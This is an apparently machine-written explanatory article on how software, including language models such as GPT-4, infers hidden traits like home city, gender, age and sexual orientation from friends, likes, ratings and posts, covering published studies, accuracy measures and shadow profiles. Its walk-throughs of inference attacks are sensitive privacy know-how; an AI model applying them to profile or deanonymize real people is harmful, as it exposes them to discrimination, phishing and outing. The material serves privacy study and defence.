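# Automatic profiling of users from social network activity, and the defences against it

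## What a user profile is and how one is built automatically

Automatic user profiling is the use of software to infer facts about people from their online activity, such as whom they follow and what they like, write and search for. Online services do it to choose advertisements and recommendations. Outsiders do it too, often using only public pages. Much of a profile is information that the person never gave to anyone.

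A single forum comment about commuting is enough to start a user profile. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains about a "nasty intersection" where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn", an unusual way of turning across traffic that is particularly common in Melbourne. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, named the city from that one phrase. With clues from two more comments, the profile becomes that of a 47-year-old woman in Melbourne. The comments are synthetic, written to resemble real ones from the discussion site Reddit without exposing anybody. In another example, the writer remembers watching the 1969 moon landing with their father and adds that it is their only specific memory from first grade. The writer doesn't state their age, but first-graders are about six, so the writer would be about 60 in 2023.

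### Attributes, profiles and inference

An attribute is a fact about a user that a profiler tries to determine, such as age, home city, income or political view. A profiler is any system that builds user profiles automatically, whoever runs it. Each attribute has possible values, and one person can have several. *You are Who You Know and How You Behave* (Gong and Liu, 2016) gives the example of a student who takes a first degree in physics and then a doctorate in computer science, and so has two values for "major". A profile is a list of attributes with their values, sometimes with a confidence score beside each. An interest profile instead lists topic categories with the share of a user's activity in each, such as 40% football, 25% cooking and 35% everything else. This is the engineering sense of "profile", and European data protection law gives "profiling" a different meaning.

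Attribute inference means using data about a user to predict an attribute they have not stated. Disclosure is the simpler case, where the user states the attribute, by filling in a birthday or writing "I'm a nurse". A user can delete a disclosed birthday, but their age can still be inferred as long as the clues to it remain. The terminology is not settled, and *Privacy in Social Media* (Beigi and Liu, 2018), a survey of the research, uses "attribute disclosure" for what most later work calls attribute inference.

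Deanonymization links a pseudonymous account to a real person or to that person's other accounts. In Beigi and Liu's formal definitions, attribute inference and deanonymization start from the same snapshot of a network, which contains the connections between users, their behaviour and their known attributes. Attribute inference fills in each target's missing attributes, whereas deanonymization matches each target to a known identity. The best-known case of deanonymization involved film ratings from 500,000 Netflix subscribers, which the company had published without names. Researchers matched records in the data to profiles on the film site IMDb without needing to infer anyone's age or city.

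A profile often helps an attacker identify the person it describes. Staab and colleagues cite an older finding that a few attributes, such as location, gender and date of birth, single out half of the US population, so an attacker who has inferred some of them can look for the person in voter records. Schneier (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization*, quotes researchers whose language models inferred home, work and interests from a handful of comments and then searched the web for the person. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, sort attributes into two groups. Identifying attributes, such as occupation, help an attacker find the person on a site like LinkedIn. Sensitive attributes, such as a health condition, do little to identify somebody but can do great harm once linked to a name.

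Deanonymization can also work without a profile. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), a journalist describes pasting unpublished drafts into Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which identified the journalist as their author. It did so even with text from high school. Hiding one's home city presumably does little to prevent this kind of recognition.

### Who builds profiles, and what each can see

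Almost anyone with an interest in other people's attributes is a potential profiler. Their aims differ, and so does the data within their reach.

| Profiler | What it can see | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| The service itself | Everything users do on it, activity elsewhere through trackers, data bought from others | To sell advertising, to recommend content |
| Advertisers | Their own customer records, the audience categories that services offer | To reach likely buyers |
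| Data brokers | Public pages and purchased records | To sell attributes to advertisers, banks and insurers |
| Criminals | Public or scraped pages, leaked records | To write convincing phishing messages, to guess security answers |
| Governments | Public pages, plus what services and brokers hand over | To identify and monitor people |
| Researchers | Public pages, official data interfaces, data from volunteers | To study behaviour, to measure the risk |

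The company that runs a social network has access to far more data about its users than outsiders do. In December 2020 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, ordered nine companies, including the owners of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Twitter and Reddit, to describe their data practices. The FTC's *Examining the Data Practices of Social Media and Video Streaming Services* (2024) reports their answers, which cover 2019 and 2020. Many of the companies collected data about activity both on and off their services, and about people who had no account. They inferred some of the data and bought other data, including household income, location and interests. Some companies also offered other businesses tracking pixels, small pieces of code on a web page that can send data about a visitor's actions back to the service.

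A service's inferences also depend on what it chooses to look for. Bedoya, a commissioner at the agency when it published the report, noted that several companies estimated users' age ranges by algorithm. Some of them estimated only ages 13 and over, so their systems could supposedly recognise a user of 13 or 14 but not one of 12.

An outsider can use only what is public. Du, Li and colleagues assume an attacker who can read a user's posts and comments, learns nothing from the username, and has an ordinary commercial or downloadable language model. The attacker needs no training in profiling. Posts that look harmless one at a time can still add up to a detailed profile, as *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out. Users also don't fully control what is public. Gong and Liu note that hiding a friend list does not hide the friendships on it, because an attacker can collect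 any connection that appears on the other person's public list.

Which defences can work depends on whether the profiler is an outsider or the service itself, because the two see different data. Outsiders do not normally see search queries, so fake queries are a defence against the search engine. Privacy settings hide a field from strangers, but the service still stores it. A carefully rewritten post may mislead an outsider who has only the text, but the service may also hold the device's location, the user's contacts and a record of every page viewed. A defence that works against an outsider may therefore fail against the service. The service can also defend users against outsiders, for instance by altering data before publishing it.

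### The common recipe

Some users state their home city, employer or age, and a profiler usually uses them as training examples. It turns the rest of each person's data into a row of numbers. Gong and Liu, who worked with 1.1 million users of Google+ and Google's app store, assign each app, book or film a 1 if the user rated or liked it and a −1 if not. A model then learns which of these signals go with which value of the attribute, such as which apps go with a certain city. Finally, the profiler applies the model to users who have not stated the attribute.

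If the reviewers of a bus timetable app who state their home city mostly state the same one, a reviewer who doesn't state a city probably lives there too. Few signals are this strong, and most models add up many weak ones. These signals come from users' connections to each other, their likes and ratings, the text they write, and their searches. Connections are informative because connected people tend to resemble each other, which is called homophily.

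Withholding an attribute may not keep it private, because the model learns from users who disclose theirs. If a user deleted every mention of their home city, the profiler could still estimate it from their apps and friends, using what it learned from those other users.

Testing the model also requires known answers. Researchers typically set aside some of the users who disclosed the attribute, hide their answers from the model and compare its predictions with what they stated. But people who conceal their politics or age may behave differently from people who disclose them. The model's accuracy on those who conceal, who are the ones that matter for privacy, could therefore be lower than the published figure, and it is hard to check without their answers.

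Large language models (LLMs), which learn to read, reason about and write text from very large amounts of it, can profile users without training on labelled examples for the task. Staab and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a dataset from a 2018 author-profiling competition, which contained 100 tweets from each of 3,000 Twitter users, labelled by gender. The best competition entry, which had trained on those examples, reached 82.2% accuracy. GPT-4, without that training, correctly identified the gender of 90.2% of 1,900 users. The gap is only approximate because the competition's test set was unavailable, so the two systems were tested on different users.

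In a second test, GPT-4 received a few fields from US census records, such as area, occupation and age, and had to predict another. It predicted place of birth, income and gender almost as well as classifiers trained on about 100,000 records. Using GPT-4 saves an attacker considerable work, because the older method needs new labelled examples, and usually a separate model, for every attribute.

### How to read an accuracy figure

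Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. It is hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of a population that has a given attribute value. The competition data held equal numbers of men and women, so blind guessing would score 50% and a score of 90% is impressive. For a rare attribute, 90% can be lower than the score from always guessing the most common value, so careful studies compare a classifier with that baseline.

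Two further measures separate the kinds of error. Precision is the share of flagged users who have the attribute, and recall is the share of users with the attribute whom the profiler flags.

Suppose 5% of 10,000 users have some attribute, perhaps a particular illness. A classifier is right 90% of the time, both for users who have the attribute and for those who do not.

- Of the 500 users with the attribute, it flags 450 and misses 50.
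- Of the 9,500 users without it, it clears 8,550 and wrongly flags 950.
- It has flagged 1,400 users in all, and 450 of them have the attribute. Precision is 450/1,400, or about 32%.

Recall and accuracy are both 90%, and yet two out of three flagged users do not have the illness. A "classifier" that flagged nobody would have an accuracy of 95%. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f* (the share of people without the attribute whom the profiler wrongly flags),

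precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The same classifier would have a precision of 90% at a base rate of 50%, but only about 8% at a base rate of 1%. To reach 90% precision at a base rate of 5% without losing recall, it could wrongly flag at most about one in 190 people who do not have the attribute.

Whether 32% is good enough depends on the use. It is excellent for an advertiser, since a flagged user is more than six times as likely to have the attribute as a user picked at random. But an insurer who turned away all 1,400 flagged users would be rejecting about 950 people who don't have the attribute.

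Many studies instead report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Most classifiers give each user a score, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen user with the attribute scores higher than a randomly chosen user without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so the classifier above has an AUC of 0.90 whether the attribute is common or rare. This makes the AUC convenient for comparing methods but rather misleading as a guide to what happens to individuals.

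For attributes with many values, such as home city, accuracy is measured by how often the profiler's first guess is right, or how often the right answer is among its first three. Here too, an average can understate the danger. Gong and Liu's method correctly identified a city where the user had lived in 57% of cases, but the figure rose above 90% when they kept only the half of users with the highest-confidence predictions. An attacker who needs only a few good phishing targets from a million accounts can also skip the doubtful cases and loses little by doing so.

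Obfuscation is the attempt to make these predictions wrong or uncertain by adding, removing or altering data. It includes decoys, which are fake posts, subscriptions or queries that hide the real ones, as well as changes to a user's real likes, searches and writing. Ideally, the profiler would do no better than someone who knows only the base rate, but there are other measures of success, such as entropy, which measures how uncertain the profiler remains. Obfuscation reduces the data's utility, meaning its usefulness for other purposes, yet searches must still return useful results and posts must still convey what their authors meant.

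## Inferring attributes from friends and connections

### Homophily and the friend vote

Homophily, the tendency of friends to be alike, has several causes. People tend to choose friends who are like themselves, and they meet many of their friends in schools, workplaces and neighbourhoods that already group people by age, income or location. Friends also influence each other. A profiler doesn't need to know which cause applies, because each makes a user's friends informative about the user.

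The simplest way to use homophily is a vote among a user's friends. Suppose a user hides their home city but has ten friends, eight of whom state theirs. Five of the eight name Leeds, two London and one York. The profiler predicts Leeds, with an estimated probability of 5/8, or about 63%. The estimated probability of any value is the number of friends who state that value divided by the number who state any value.

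A user's friends can help reveal their location, since most people still know many others who live nearby. A systematic review, *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, describes a Facebook model that used friendships and addresses to place 69.1% of users within 25 miles of their true location.

The vote works badly when one value is much more common than the others. Suppose 80% of users support party A and 20% support party B. Among the friends of a typical B supporter, 40% support B, compared with 15% among the friends of an A supporter. That is considerable homophily, and yet a B supporter with ten friends has on average six who support A, so the vote gives the wrong answer. A better method asks how likely this mix of friends would be in each case. If each friend counts as independent evidence, a list of four B supporters and six A supporters is about six times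 as likely for a B supporter as for an A supporter:

(0.40/0.15)⁴ × (0.60/0.85)⁶ ≈ 6.3.

Before the profiler considers the friends, the odds that the user supports B are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 6.3 gives odds of about 1.6, or a probability of 61%. The profiler would therefore infer B from this calculation, but A from a vote among the same ten friends. Classifiers that learn from users who disclose the attribute can make this kind of correction automatically.

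### Early tests on friendships and groups

In *To Join or Not to Join*, Zheleva and Getoor (2009) compared the friend vote with other methods on real networks. Their data included 9,179 users of the photo site Flickr, from 55 countries, and the Facebook profiles of 1,598 first-year students at a small college, 965 of whom stated their political views. They treated a random half of the profiles as private and predicted the hidden attribute from the other half.

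| Method | Country (Flickr) | Gender (Facebook) | Political views (Facebook) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common value | 27.7% | 50.0% | 56.5% |
| Friend vote | 28.4% | 50.2% | 57.6% |
| Classifier trained on friend lists | 56.5% | 68.6% | 58.1% |
| Classifier trained on groups | 63.5% | 73.4% | 45.2% |
| Classifier trained on both | 64.8% | 72.5% | 57.8% |

The friend vote was hardly better than the baseline. It relies on homophily, and the Facebook data had almost none. Only 49.9% of friendships were between students of the same gender, which is what chance would produce. Friends shared political views in 40.3% of cases, compared with about 38% if these students' friendships were random. On Flickr, the vote assigned most users to the United States, probably because Americans were the largest group in many friend lists.

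The classifier trained on friend lists did much better for country and gender. Its input has one column for every person in the network, with a 1 if the user is linked to that person and a 0 if not, and it learns which links are associated with each attribute value. It does not use the friends' own attributes. If most people linked to a certain camera club organiser live in Portugal, a link to the organiser suggests Portugal even if the organiser lives in Brazil.

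Surprisingly, this worked for gender even in a network without gender homophily. A likely explanation is monophily, a pattern that Kristen Altenburger and Johan Ugander of Stanford described in research covered by *Friends of friends reveal our hidden online traits* (2018). Some people have mostly female friends and others mostly male friends, whatever their own gender, so a person's friends can resemble each other without resembling that person. A user's friends of friends can therefore reveal an attribute that the user's friends do not.

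Groups were even more informative, provided their members had something relevant in common. Zheleva and Getoor measured this with entropy, which is 0 if all members share one value and rises as the group becomes more mixed. A group with 90% of its members from one country and 10% from another has an entropy of about 0.47, while an even split gives 1. When they kept only groups with entropy below 0.5 and enough public profiles, accuracy on Flickr rose to 83.6%, but the classifier could then make predictions for only about half of the private users. One useful group, which had the name of a Mexican magazine, PONX, helped the researchers conclude that a member who claimed to be from all over the world was most likely from Mexico.

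For political views, the group classifier did worse than the baseline. The Facebook data contained no groups, so Zheleva and Getoor used favourite books, music and films instead, and these may have had little to do with the students' politics. For Flickr, they discarded 34% of the profiles because they could not match the stated location to a country, so the accuracy may not hold for people who are vague about where they live.

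### Sexual orientation from Facebook friends

Friendships can also reveal much more sensitive attributes. In 2007 Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, two MIT students, tried to predict men's sexual orientation from their Facebook friends. *Project 'Gaydar'* (Johnson, 2009) reports that they trained their program on men whose profiles indicated that they were straight (1,544), bisexual (21) or gay (33).

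FlowingData reports that gay men had on average about seven times as many gay friends as straight men did. Gay friends could still be a minority of a gay man's friend list, in which case a majority vote among his friends would have misclassified him. Jernigan and Mistree instead used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate the probability that a man is gay from the percentage of his friends who say they are gay. In their test data, this method misclassified 17% of gay men and 22% of straight men.

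At those error rates, most of the men the program flagged as gay would be straight, because the base rate is low. Of the men in the training data who appeared as either gay or straight, about 2% were gay, and at that rate only about 7% of flagged men would be gay. Gay men could make up a larger share of those who leave the field blank, but even at a base rate of 10%, about seven in ten flagged men would be straight. A false label can do as much harm as a correct one where it is dangerous to be thought gay.

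The students then applied the program to 947 men who had not stated their orientation. They knew privately that ten of these men were gay, and the program identified all ten. This is weak evidence, because a program that labelled every man gay would have passed the same check. Johnson also reports that the method worked less well for bisexual people and lesbians. Hal Abelson, who taught the class, told Heussner (*'Gaydar' on Facebook*, 2009) that the project could not meet rigorous scientific standards in a classroom setting.

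However, later work supports the basic finding. The systematic review reports an AUC of around 0.80 for this study and for two others, both of the defunct social network Friendster.

### Gong and Liu's attack

Many users have few friends who disclose anything. In the Google+ data that Gong and Liu used, the average user had fewer than ten friends, and only about 8% of users named one of the 70 cities in the study. A typical user would therefore have at most one friend who could vote on their city. Gong and Liu dealt with this by also collecting votes from users further away in the network and by using the apps, books and films that people had reviewed as further evidence.

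The combined network had three kinds of node: users, reviewed items and attribute values, such as "Chicago" or "physics". Links joined users to their friends, the items they reviewed and the values they stated. The network contained 1,111,905 users, 48,706 items and 210 values (62 majors, 78 employers and 70 cities).

The attack starts with a stock of points at the target, the user whose attributes it is meant to infer. It then spreads the points through the network in rounds, so that the users most closely connected to the target end up with the most. Suppose the target starts with 100 points. Each round applies three rules:

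- Backtracking returns a fixed share of every user's points to the target. Gong and Liu set this share at 10%, so in the first round 10 points stay with the target and 90 move on.
- Dividing splits the remaining points equally among friends, people who reviewed the same items and people who state the same attribute values. A target who states no attributes has no links of the last kind, so 45 points go to friends and 45 to fellow reviewers. If there are three friends, each receives 15. If the target reviewed two apps, each app carries 22.5 points, which its reviewers share equally. An app with five reviewers, including the target, gives each of them 4.5 points, but one with 4,500 reviewers gives each only 0.005.
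- Aggregating adds up what each user has received. A friend who also reviewed the app with five reviewers now has 19.5 points.

A shared interest in an obscure app thus counts for far more than a shared interest in a popular one. In the next round, everyone who holds points passes them on in the same way, and the points reach friends of friends. The attack runs for 20 rounds, by which time the totals have settled. In matrix form, a round is

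**s**ₙₑₓₜ = α**e** + (1 − α)**M**ᵀ**s**,

where **s** lists the points each user holds, **e** has the whole stock at the target and zero everywhere else, **M** gives the fraction that each user passes to every other user, and α is the share that goes back to the target. Without backtracking (α = 0), the points would eventually settle into the same pattern wherever they started, and every target would get the same prediction.

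The final vote uses these totals as weights. It splits each user's points equally among the attribute values that the user states, so someone with 12 points who lists two cities and an employer contributes 4 to each. The city with the most points is the predicted city for the target, and the same rule applies to majors and employers.

To test the attack, Gong and Liu hid the attributes of about 1,050 users who had reviewed at least five items, choosing five users for each attribute value. The 57% accuracy for cities given earlier and the figure of over 90% for the half of users with the highest confidence scores both come from this sample. A user's score was high if the votes formed two distinct clusters, with a few values far ahead of the rest.

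The sample does not represent all 1.1 million users, most of whom had reviewed nothing. Any city where the person had lived counted as correct, which is easier than predicting their current home. But the sample contained as many users from the less common cities as from the most common ones, which made the task harder because guessing a popular city gained little.

Averaged across majors, employers and cities, the combined attack's first guess was right for about 43% of test users, judging by its gains over other methods. The best method that used only friends reached about 36%, and the best that used only reviews about 21%. Always guessing the most common value gave about 7%. Friendships were therefore much more informative than reviews, but adding reviews improved accuracy. The way the two were combined also mattered, since an ordinary classifier given friends and reviews side by side did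 worse than the best friends-only method.

The Google+ data came from 2011, and Gong and Liu acknowledge that it may not represent the whole network. They also gave every link the same weight, although close friends presumably reveal more about a user than distant acquaintances do. An attacker who learned the weights from data could probably infer attributes more accurately.

### Graph neural networks

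Gong and Liu chose the rules for spreading points by hand. A graph neural network learns its rules from examples. Each user starts with a row of numbers, which might describe their reviews or the words in their posts. The network then processes these rows in layers. In a simple version, each layer replaces a user's row with a mixture of the old row and the average of the friends' rows:

new row = *f*(**A** × own row + **B** × average of friends' rows).

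**A** and **B** are tables of weights, and *f* is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The rows that travel along the links are called messages. After one layer, a user's row contains information from friends, and after two, also from friends of friends. A last step turns the row into a probability for each attribute value. During training, the software compares these probabilities with the stated values of users who disclose the attribute and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.

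The friend vote is a special case with one layer, in which the rows contain only stated attribute values and **B** leaves them unchanged. Gong and Liu's attack also passes messages, but the messages are points and the weights are fixed. Many layers of averaging can make the rows of different users nearly identical, a problem similar to one in Gong and Liu's attack, where the points settle into one pattern when there is no backtracking.

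Weak homophily makes the messages less useful. Suppose two groups are the same size, and some number in the row averages +1 in one group and −1 in the other. If a share *h* of each user's friends belong to the user's own group, the expected average among the friends is 2*h* − 1 times that group's average.

- At *h* = 0.9 the multiplier is 0.8. The friends largely confirm the user's own data, and averaging over many of them removes noise.
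- At *h* = 0.5 it is 0, so the friends' average contains no information about the group. A model that simply averages the user's row with the friends' average halves the signal in the user's own data.
- At *h* = 0.1 it is −0.8. The friend vote would be wrong for nearly everyone, but a graph neural network can learn a negative weight for the friends' average and use the pattern.

The last case resembles gender on a dating site, where most links join men and women. A network in which opposites connect can therefore reveal as much as one in which similar people connect. Inference is harder when links have little to do with the attribute. Monophily may still help, because after two layers a message can include the proportion of women among a friend's own friends. Averaging all the rows together can destroy this information, so models for weakly homophilous networks often keep the rows for the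 user, friends and friends of friends separate.

A more flexible model cannot infer an attribute from friendships that carry no information about it. In Zheleva and Getoor's college data, even the classifier trained on friend lists beat the baseline for political views by less than two percentage points. A graph neural network that used only those friendships would probably have done little better.

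### Why hiding a friend list is not enough

A user who hides their friend list still appears on their friends' lists. If 40 of a user's 100 friends leave theirs public, a stranger can recover 40 of the friendships, which is usually plenty for inferring the user's attributes by a vote among those friends. The stranger has to find the friends' pages first, so hiding the list makes it harder to look up one particular person's friends. It offers much less protection against someone who has already copied a large part of the network.

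Group memberships had the same weakness when Zheleva and Getoor wrote. A public group's membership list included people with private profiles, and neither Facebook nor Flickr let users hide their membership of such groups.

What friends write can also reveal a user's attributes. The systematic review cites a study that predicted the gender of Twitter users from the words, hashtags and popularity of the accounts they were connected to. Its predictions were right 80.0% of the time, compared with 79.5% when it used the person's own data. Another study reached 80% using only messages that other people had sent to the user. This evidence would remain even if someone deleted all their own posts. They could cut or add friend links to mislead the profiler, which a later section covers.

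### Shadow profiles

A service may be able to infer facts about people who have never joined it. A shadow profile is a hidden file of such inferences, drawn from what the person's friends have shared. The service can learn who those friends are from address books, since many apps ask to read a phone's contacts. If several members have a non-member's number in their contacts, the service has a partial list of that person's friends.

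Researchers have tested this by reconstructing what a service could have known. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) showed that members' friendships and their email contacts outside the network could reveal many of the relationships between non-members. They used real Facebook data but had to simulate how the network grew. Later tests on Friendster used the actual order in which people joined. Researchers predicted the sexual orientation and marital status of people who had not yet signed up, and the predictions improved as members shared more.

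In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) ran their test on a network that was still active. They sampled 1,017 Twitter users and treated anyone a user had mentioned at least four times as a friend. For each user, they kept only the friends who had joined Twitter before the user and had used its phone app, which they took as a sign that the friend had shared an address book. They then predicted that the user lived in the city most common among these friends, and compared the prediction with the location the user's account later revealed.

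The predicted city was correct for 32% of users, and the median error was 68.7 km. Predictions based on randomly chosen Twitter users had a median error of about 6,300 km and were almost never the right city. This random baseline is weak because the users were spread over many countries and most of their friends lived in the same country as they did. Methods that use all the available data about existing members are a more informative comparison. Their typical errors are between 28 and 57 km, so the crude vote among earlier members was only somewhat less accurate.

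Garcia and colleagues also tried to predict the content of users' short biographies. Their predictions were no better than chance over the whole sample, and beat chance only for people with an above-average number of friends already on Twitter. Friends seem to predict where someone lives much better than how they describe themselves.

The study is limited because everyone in its sample eventually joined Twitter, and people who never join may have different friends. It also identified friendships from tweets that users wrote after joining, instead of from the address books that Twitter would have had beforehand. Garcia and colleagues found no evidence that any company builds shadow profiles. The data on people without accounts that the FTC described is not evidence of shadow profiles either, because a company can hold such data without inferring anything from it.

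A non-member has no account settings to change, and the friend who uploads an address book makes the decision for everyone in it. One friend who withholds their contacts does little to protect that person if a few others share theirs, because the prediction does not depend on any single friend. Garcia and colleagues repeated their test with random subsets of friends, varying the probability that each friend shared their contacts from 10% to 90%. The error fell as more friends shared, but even at the low end it was still far below that of the random comparison.

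## Inferring interests and traits from likes, ratings and posts

People who hide all their friendships still leave a record of likes, ratings and posts. Researchers inferred attributes from all three before large language models existed, and some of their statistical methods are still in use. For example, Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, inferred gender from film ratings with logistic regression and three other standard classifiers. Language models, covered in the next section, have changed how researchers analyse posts far more than how they analyse likes and ratings.

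### From likes to traits

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used Facebook Likes to predict traits ranging from age to drug use. The data came from 58,466 American users of the Facebook app myPersonality, who volunteered their profiles and Likes. Many also took psychological tests or answered surveys. Likes were public by default at the time, so outsiders could collect them too.

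The Likes form a table with one row per user and one column per page, where a cell contains 1 if the user liked the page and 0 if not. With 55,814 pages, the table has about 3.3 billion cells, but only roughly 10 million (0.3%) contain a 1. A regression with a separate weight for every page would work badly on such data. For example, only 856 people had answered the question about drugs, so 55,814 weights could fit their answers perfectly without predicting anyone else's.

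Kosinski and colleagues compressed their table of users and liked pages with singular value decomposition, which finds sets of pages that the same people tend to like. Each pattern, or component, gives every page a weight, and a user's score on the component is the sum of the weights of the pages they liked. Keeping the 100 strongest components reduced each user's row from 55,814 numbers to 100. For drug use, sexual orientation and parents' separation, which were known for fewer users, they kept 30. This step does not use the traits, so even users who disclose none of them help to reveal the patterns.

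The last step is a regression on the component scores. For a yes-or-no trait that a user has with probability *p*, it takes the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀,

where C₁ to C₁₀₀ are the user's scores, and the software chooses α and the βs to fit users whose trait is known. Take an invented case with one component, on which a games console has a weight of 0.6 and a science fiction series 0.5. Someone who liked both scores 1.1. If α is −0.5 and β₁ is 2, the right-hand side is 1.7 and the probability that the user is a man is 85%. A user with a score of 0 would get 38%, which happens to be the share of men in the sample. For numeric traits such as age, the right-hand side predicts the value directly.

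Kosinski and colleagues tested the method by splitting the users into ten parts and predicting the traits of the users in each part with a model fitted to the other nine. The table gives their results for several yes-or-no traits.

| Trait | AUC | Base rate in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| African American or white | 0.95 | 14% African American, 73% white |
| Gender | 0.93 | 62% women |
| Sexual orientation, men | 0.88 | 4.3% gay |
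| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 | 65% liberal |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 | 90% Christian |
| Sexual orientation, women | 0.75 | 2.4% lesbian |
| Parents together until the user was 21 | 0.60 | 56% together |

Relationship status and the use of alcohol, drugs and cigarettes fell between 0.65 and 0.73.

Few of these predictions relied on Likes that were explicitly about the trait. Fewer than 5% of the users classed as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model drew on weaker but more popular signals, such as Likes for Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. Some signals had no obvious link to the trait, such as liking curly fries, which was among the best predictors of high intelligence. A user who wants to hide a trait can remove the obvious Likes, but is unlikely to guess which of the others also help predict it.

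A profiler does not need many Likes. Kosinski and colleagues took 500 users with at least 300 Likes each and predicted their gender, age and openness from random subsets of those Likes. Predictions from even one Like were better than chance, and each further Like improved them less than the one before.

### Reading the headline figures

According to the study's abstract, the model correctly discriminates between gay and straight men "in 88% of cases". This figure is the AUC, so each "case" is a pair of men, one gay and one straight, rather than a single account.

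Because few men in the sample were gay, far fewer than 88% of the men a profiler flagged would be gay. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 allows a classifier that correctly classifies about 80% of gay men and 80% of straight men. Among 10,000 men with the sample's base rate of 4.3%, it would flag 344 of the 430 gay men and 1,914 of the 9,570 straight men, so only 15% of the flagged men would be gay. A stricter cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of straight men would raise this to about 53%, but would miss three quarters of the gay men.

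Some later researchers have misread the study's figures as accuracy rates. Roy and colleagues, for example, say it predicted age, personality, intelligence and parental separation, among other things, with 85–95% accuracy. But the AUC for parental separation was only 0.60, and the results for age, personality and intelligence were correlations, which are not percentages.

A correlation of 1 means the predictions track the true values perfectly, and 0 means they are useless. The correlation for age was 0.75. Ages in the sample had a standard deviation of 10 years, so the typical error was about 6.6 years, compared with 10 for guessing the average age every time. Personality was harder to predict, and the best result was 0.43, for openness to experience. Satisfaction with life reached only 0.17. As *Toward Psychoinformatics* explains, a correlation of 0.40 means that two measures share 16%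 of their variance, which is weak evidence about any one person.

Kosinski and colleagues point out that the correlation for openness is close to the 0.50 between two sittings of the same personality test. That 0.50 is low, because the test had only 20 questions for five traits. Still, the basic result seems solid. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites Azucar and others' meta-analysis of social media studies, in which the correlations ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Income is about as predictable. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) reached a correlation of 0.43 for 2,623 Americans using Likes and status updates, and up to 0.49 with demographic facts added.

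### Gender from film ratings

Ratings contain more information than likes, because they also record dislike. *BlurMe* (Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis, 2012) showed that a film recommendation service could infer users' gender from ratings alone if some other users had disclosed their gender. The paper also proposed a defence, which a later section covers.

The main test in *BlurM(or)e* (Strucks, Slokom and Larson, 2019) inferred users' gender from MovieLens, a public dataset with about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. Each user is represented by a row of ratings from 1 to 5, with a 0 for every film they did not rate, and the classifier learns a weight for each film. Logistic regression classified 80.2% of users correctly, with an AUC of 0.85. Always guessing "man" would have been right for 72% of users, and the classifier made about 30% fewer errors than that.

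Much of the information comes from which films people choose to rate. One of the classifiers used only whether the user had rated each film, not the scores, and its AUC was still 0.81.

When Strucks and colleagues rebuilt the experiment, their logistic regression reached only 76%. Rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 raised this to 81%. Differences of a few percentage points between published methods may therefore come from how the researchers prepared the data. A later neural network reached 82%, a small gain for a more complex model.

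To find out why ratings reveal gender, Roy and colleagues asked 630 people how much they liked each of 21 film genres. After adjustment for the other genres, the odds that a participant was a man were 5.4 times as high among those who strongly liked action films as among those who did not like them at all. For romance, the odds that the participant was a woman were 2.5 times as high. Nearly three quarters of the participants were students or teachers, so the exact ratios may not apply more widely. Roy and colleagues then counted how many of each user's films belonged to typically male or typically female genres. Classifiers predicted gender better with these counts and the ratings than with the ratings alone.

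A service can also choose which films to ask about. Many services ask new users to rate a few items, supposedly to improve their recommendations. Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013), in *Recommending with an Agenda*, designed a method that uses these questions to find out a hidden attribute. It models each rating as

rating = **u** · **v** + *z* + noise,

where **u** describes the user's tastes, **v** describes the film on the same scales, and *z* is the film's average shift for users of one gender. If a film's shift is +0.5 for women and −0.5 for men, a rating well above what the user's tastes would predict suggests a woman. The simplest strategy asks first about the films with the largest gap between the two shifts. A more elaborate one uses the answers so far to choose the next film.

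With 20 well-chosen films per user, the results were reasonably close to those from complete rating histories. The recommendations were about as good as when the films came in random order, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything. This was a simulation in which the program could ask only about films the user had already rated, and it is not evidence that any service does this.

Bhagat and colleagues also predicted age and political affiliation. With complete histories, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.91 for telling MovieLens users aged 18–35 from those aged 36–65, and 0.78 for telling Democrats from Republicans by their ratings of 50 television programmes.

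### Building an interest profile from posts

Likes and ratings already come as lists of items. To turn free text into a list of interests, a profiler needs to decide what each post is about. Slides from 2014 by Viejo, a researcher who designs defences for users of search engines, describe a simple method with three steps:

- Extract the noun phrases from each post with language-processing software.
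- Match each phrase to a category in a topic directory. Viejo used the Open Directory Project, a catalogue of websites that volunteers had sorted into a tree of subjects.
- Count the phrases in each category and divide by the total.

The example in the slides has two posts. "Planet found orbiting sun-like star" contains the phrases "planet" and "sun-like star", which both belong to Science. "Communications satellite falls after launch" contains "communications satellite", which the directory places under Business, and "launch", which it places under Science. Three of the four phrases are under Science, so the interest profile is 75% Science and 25% Business.

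Two posts are too few for a reliable profile. Both are about space, yet Business gets 25% only because of where the directory files one phrase. "Launch" could equally refer to a new phone. Viejo gives a similar example from search, where "Mercury" may mean the planet or the chemical element. Such errors should partly cancel out over hundreds of posts, unless the directory misfiles a phrase that the user writes often. Counting also doesn't measure attitude, so someone who regularly complains about football gets a high share for Sports.

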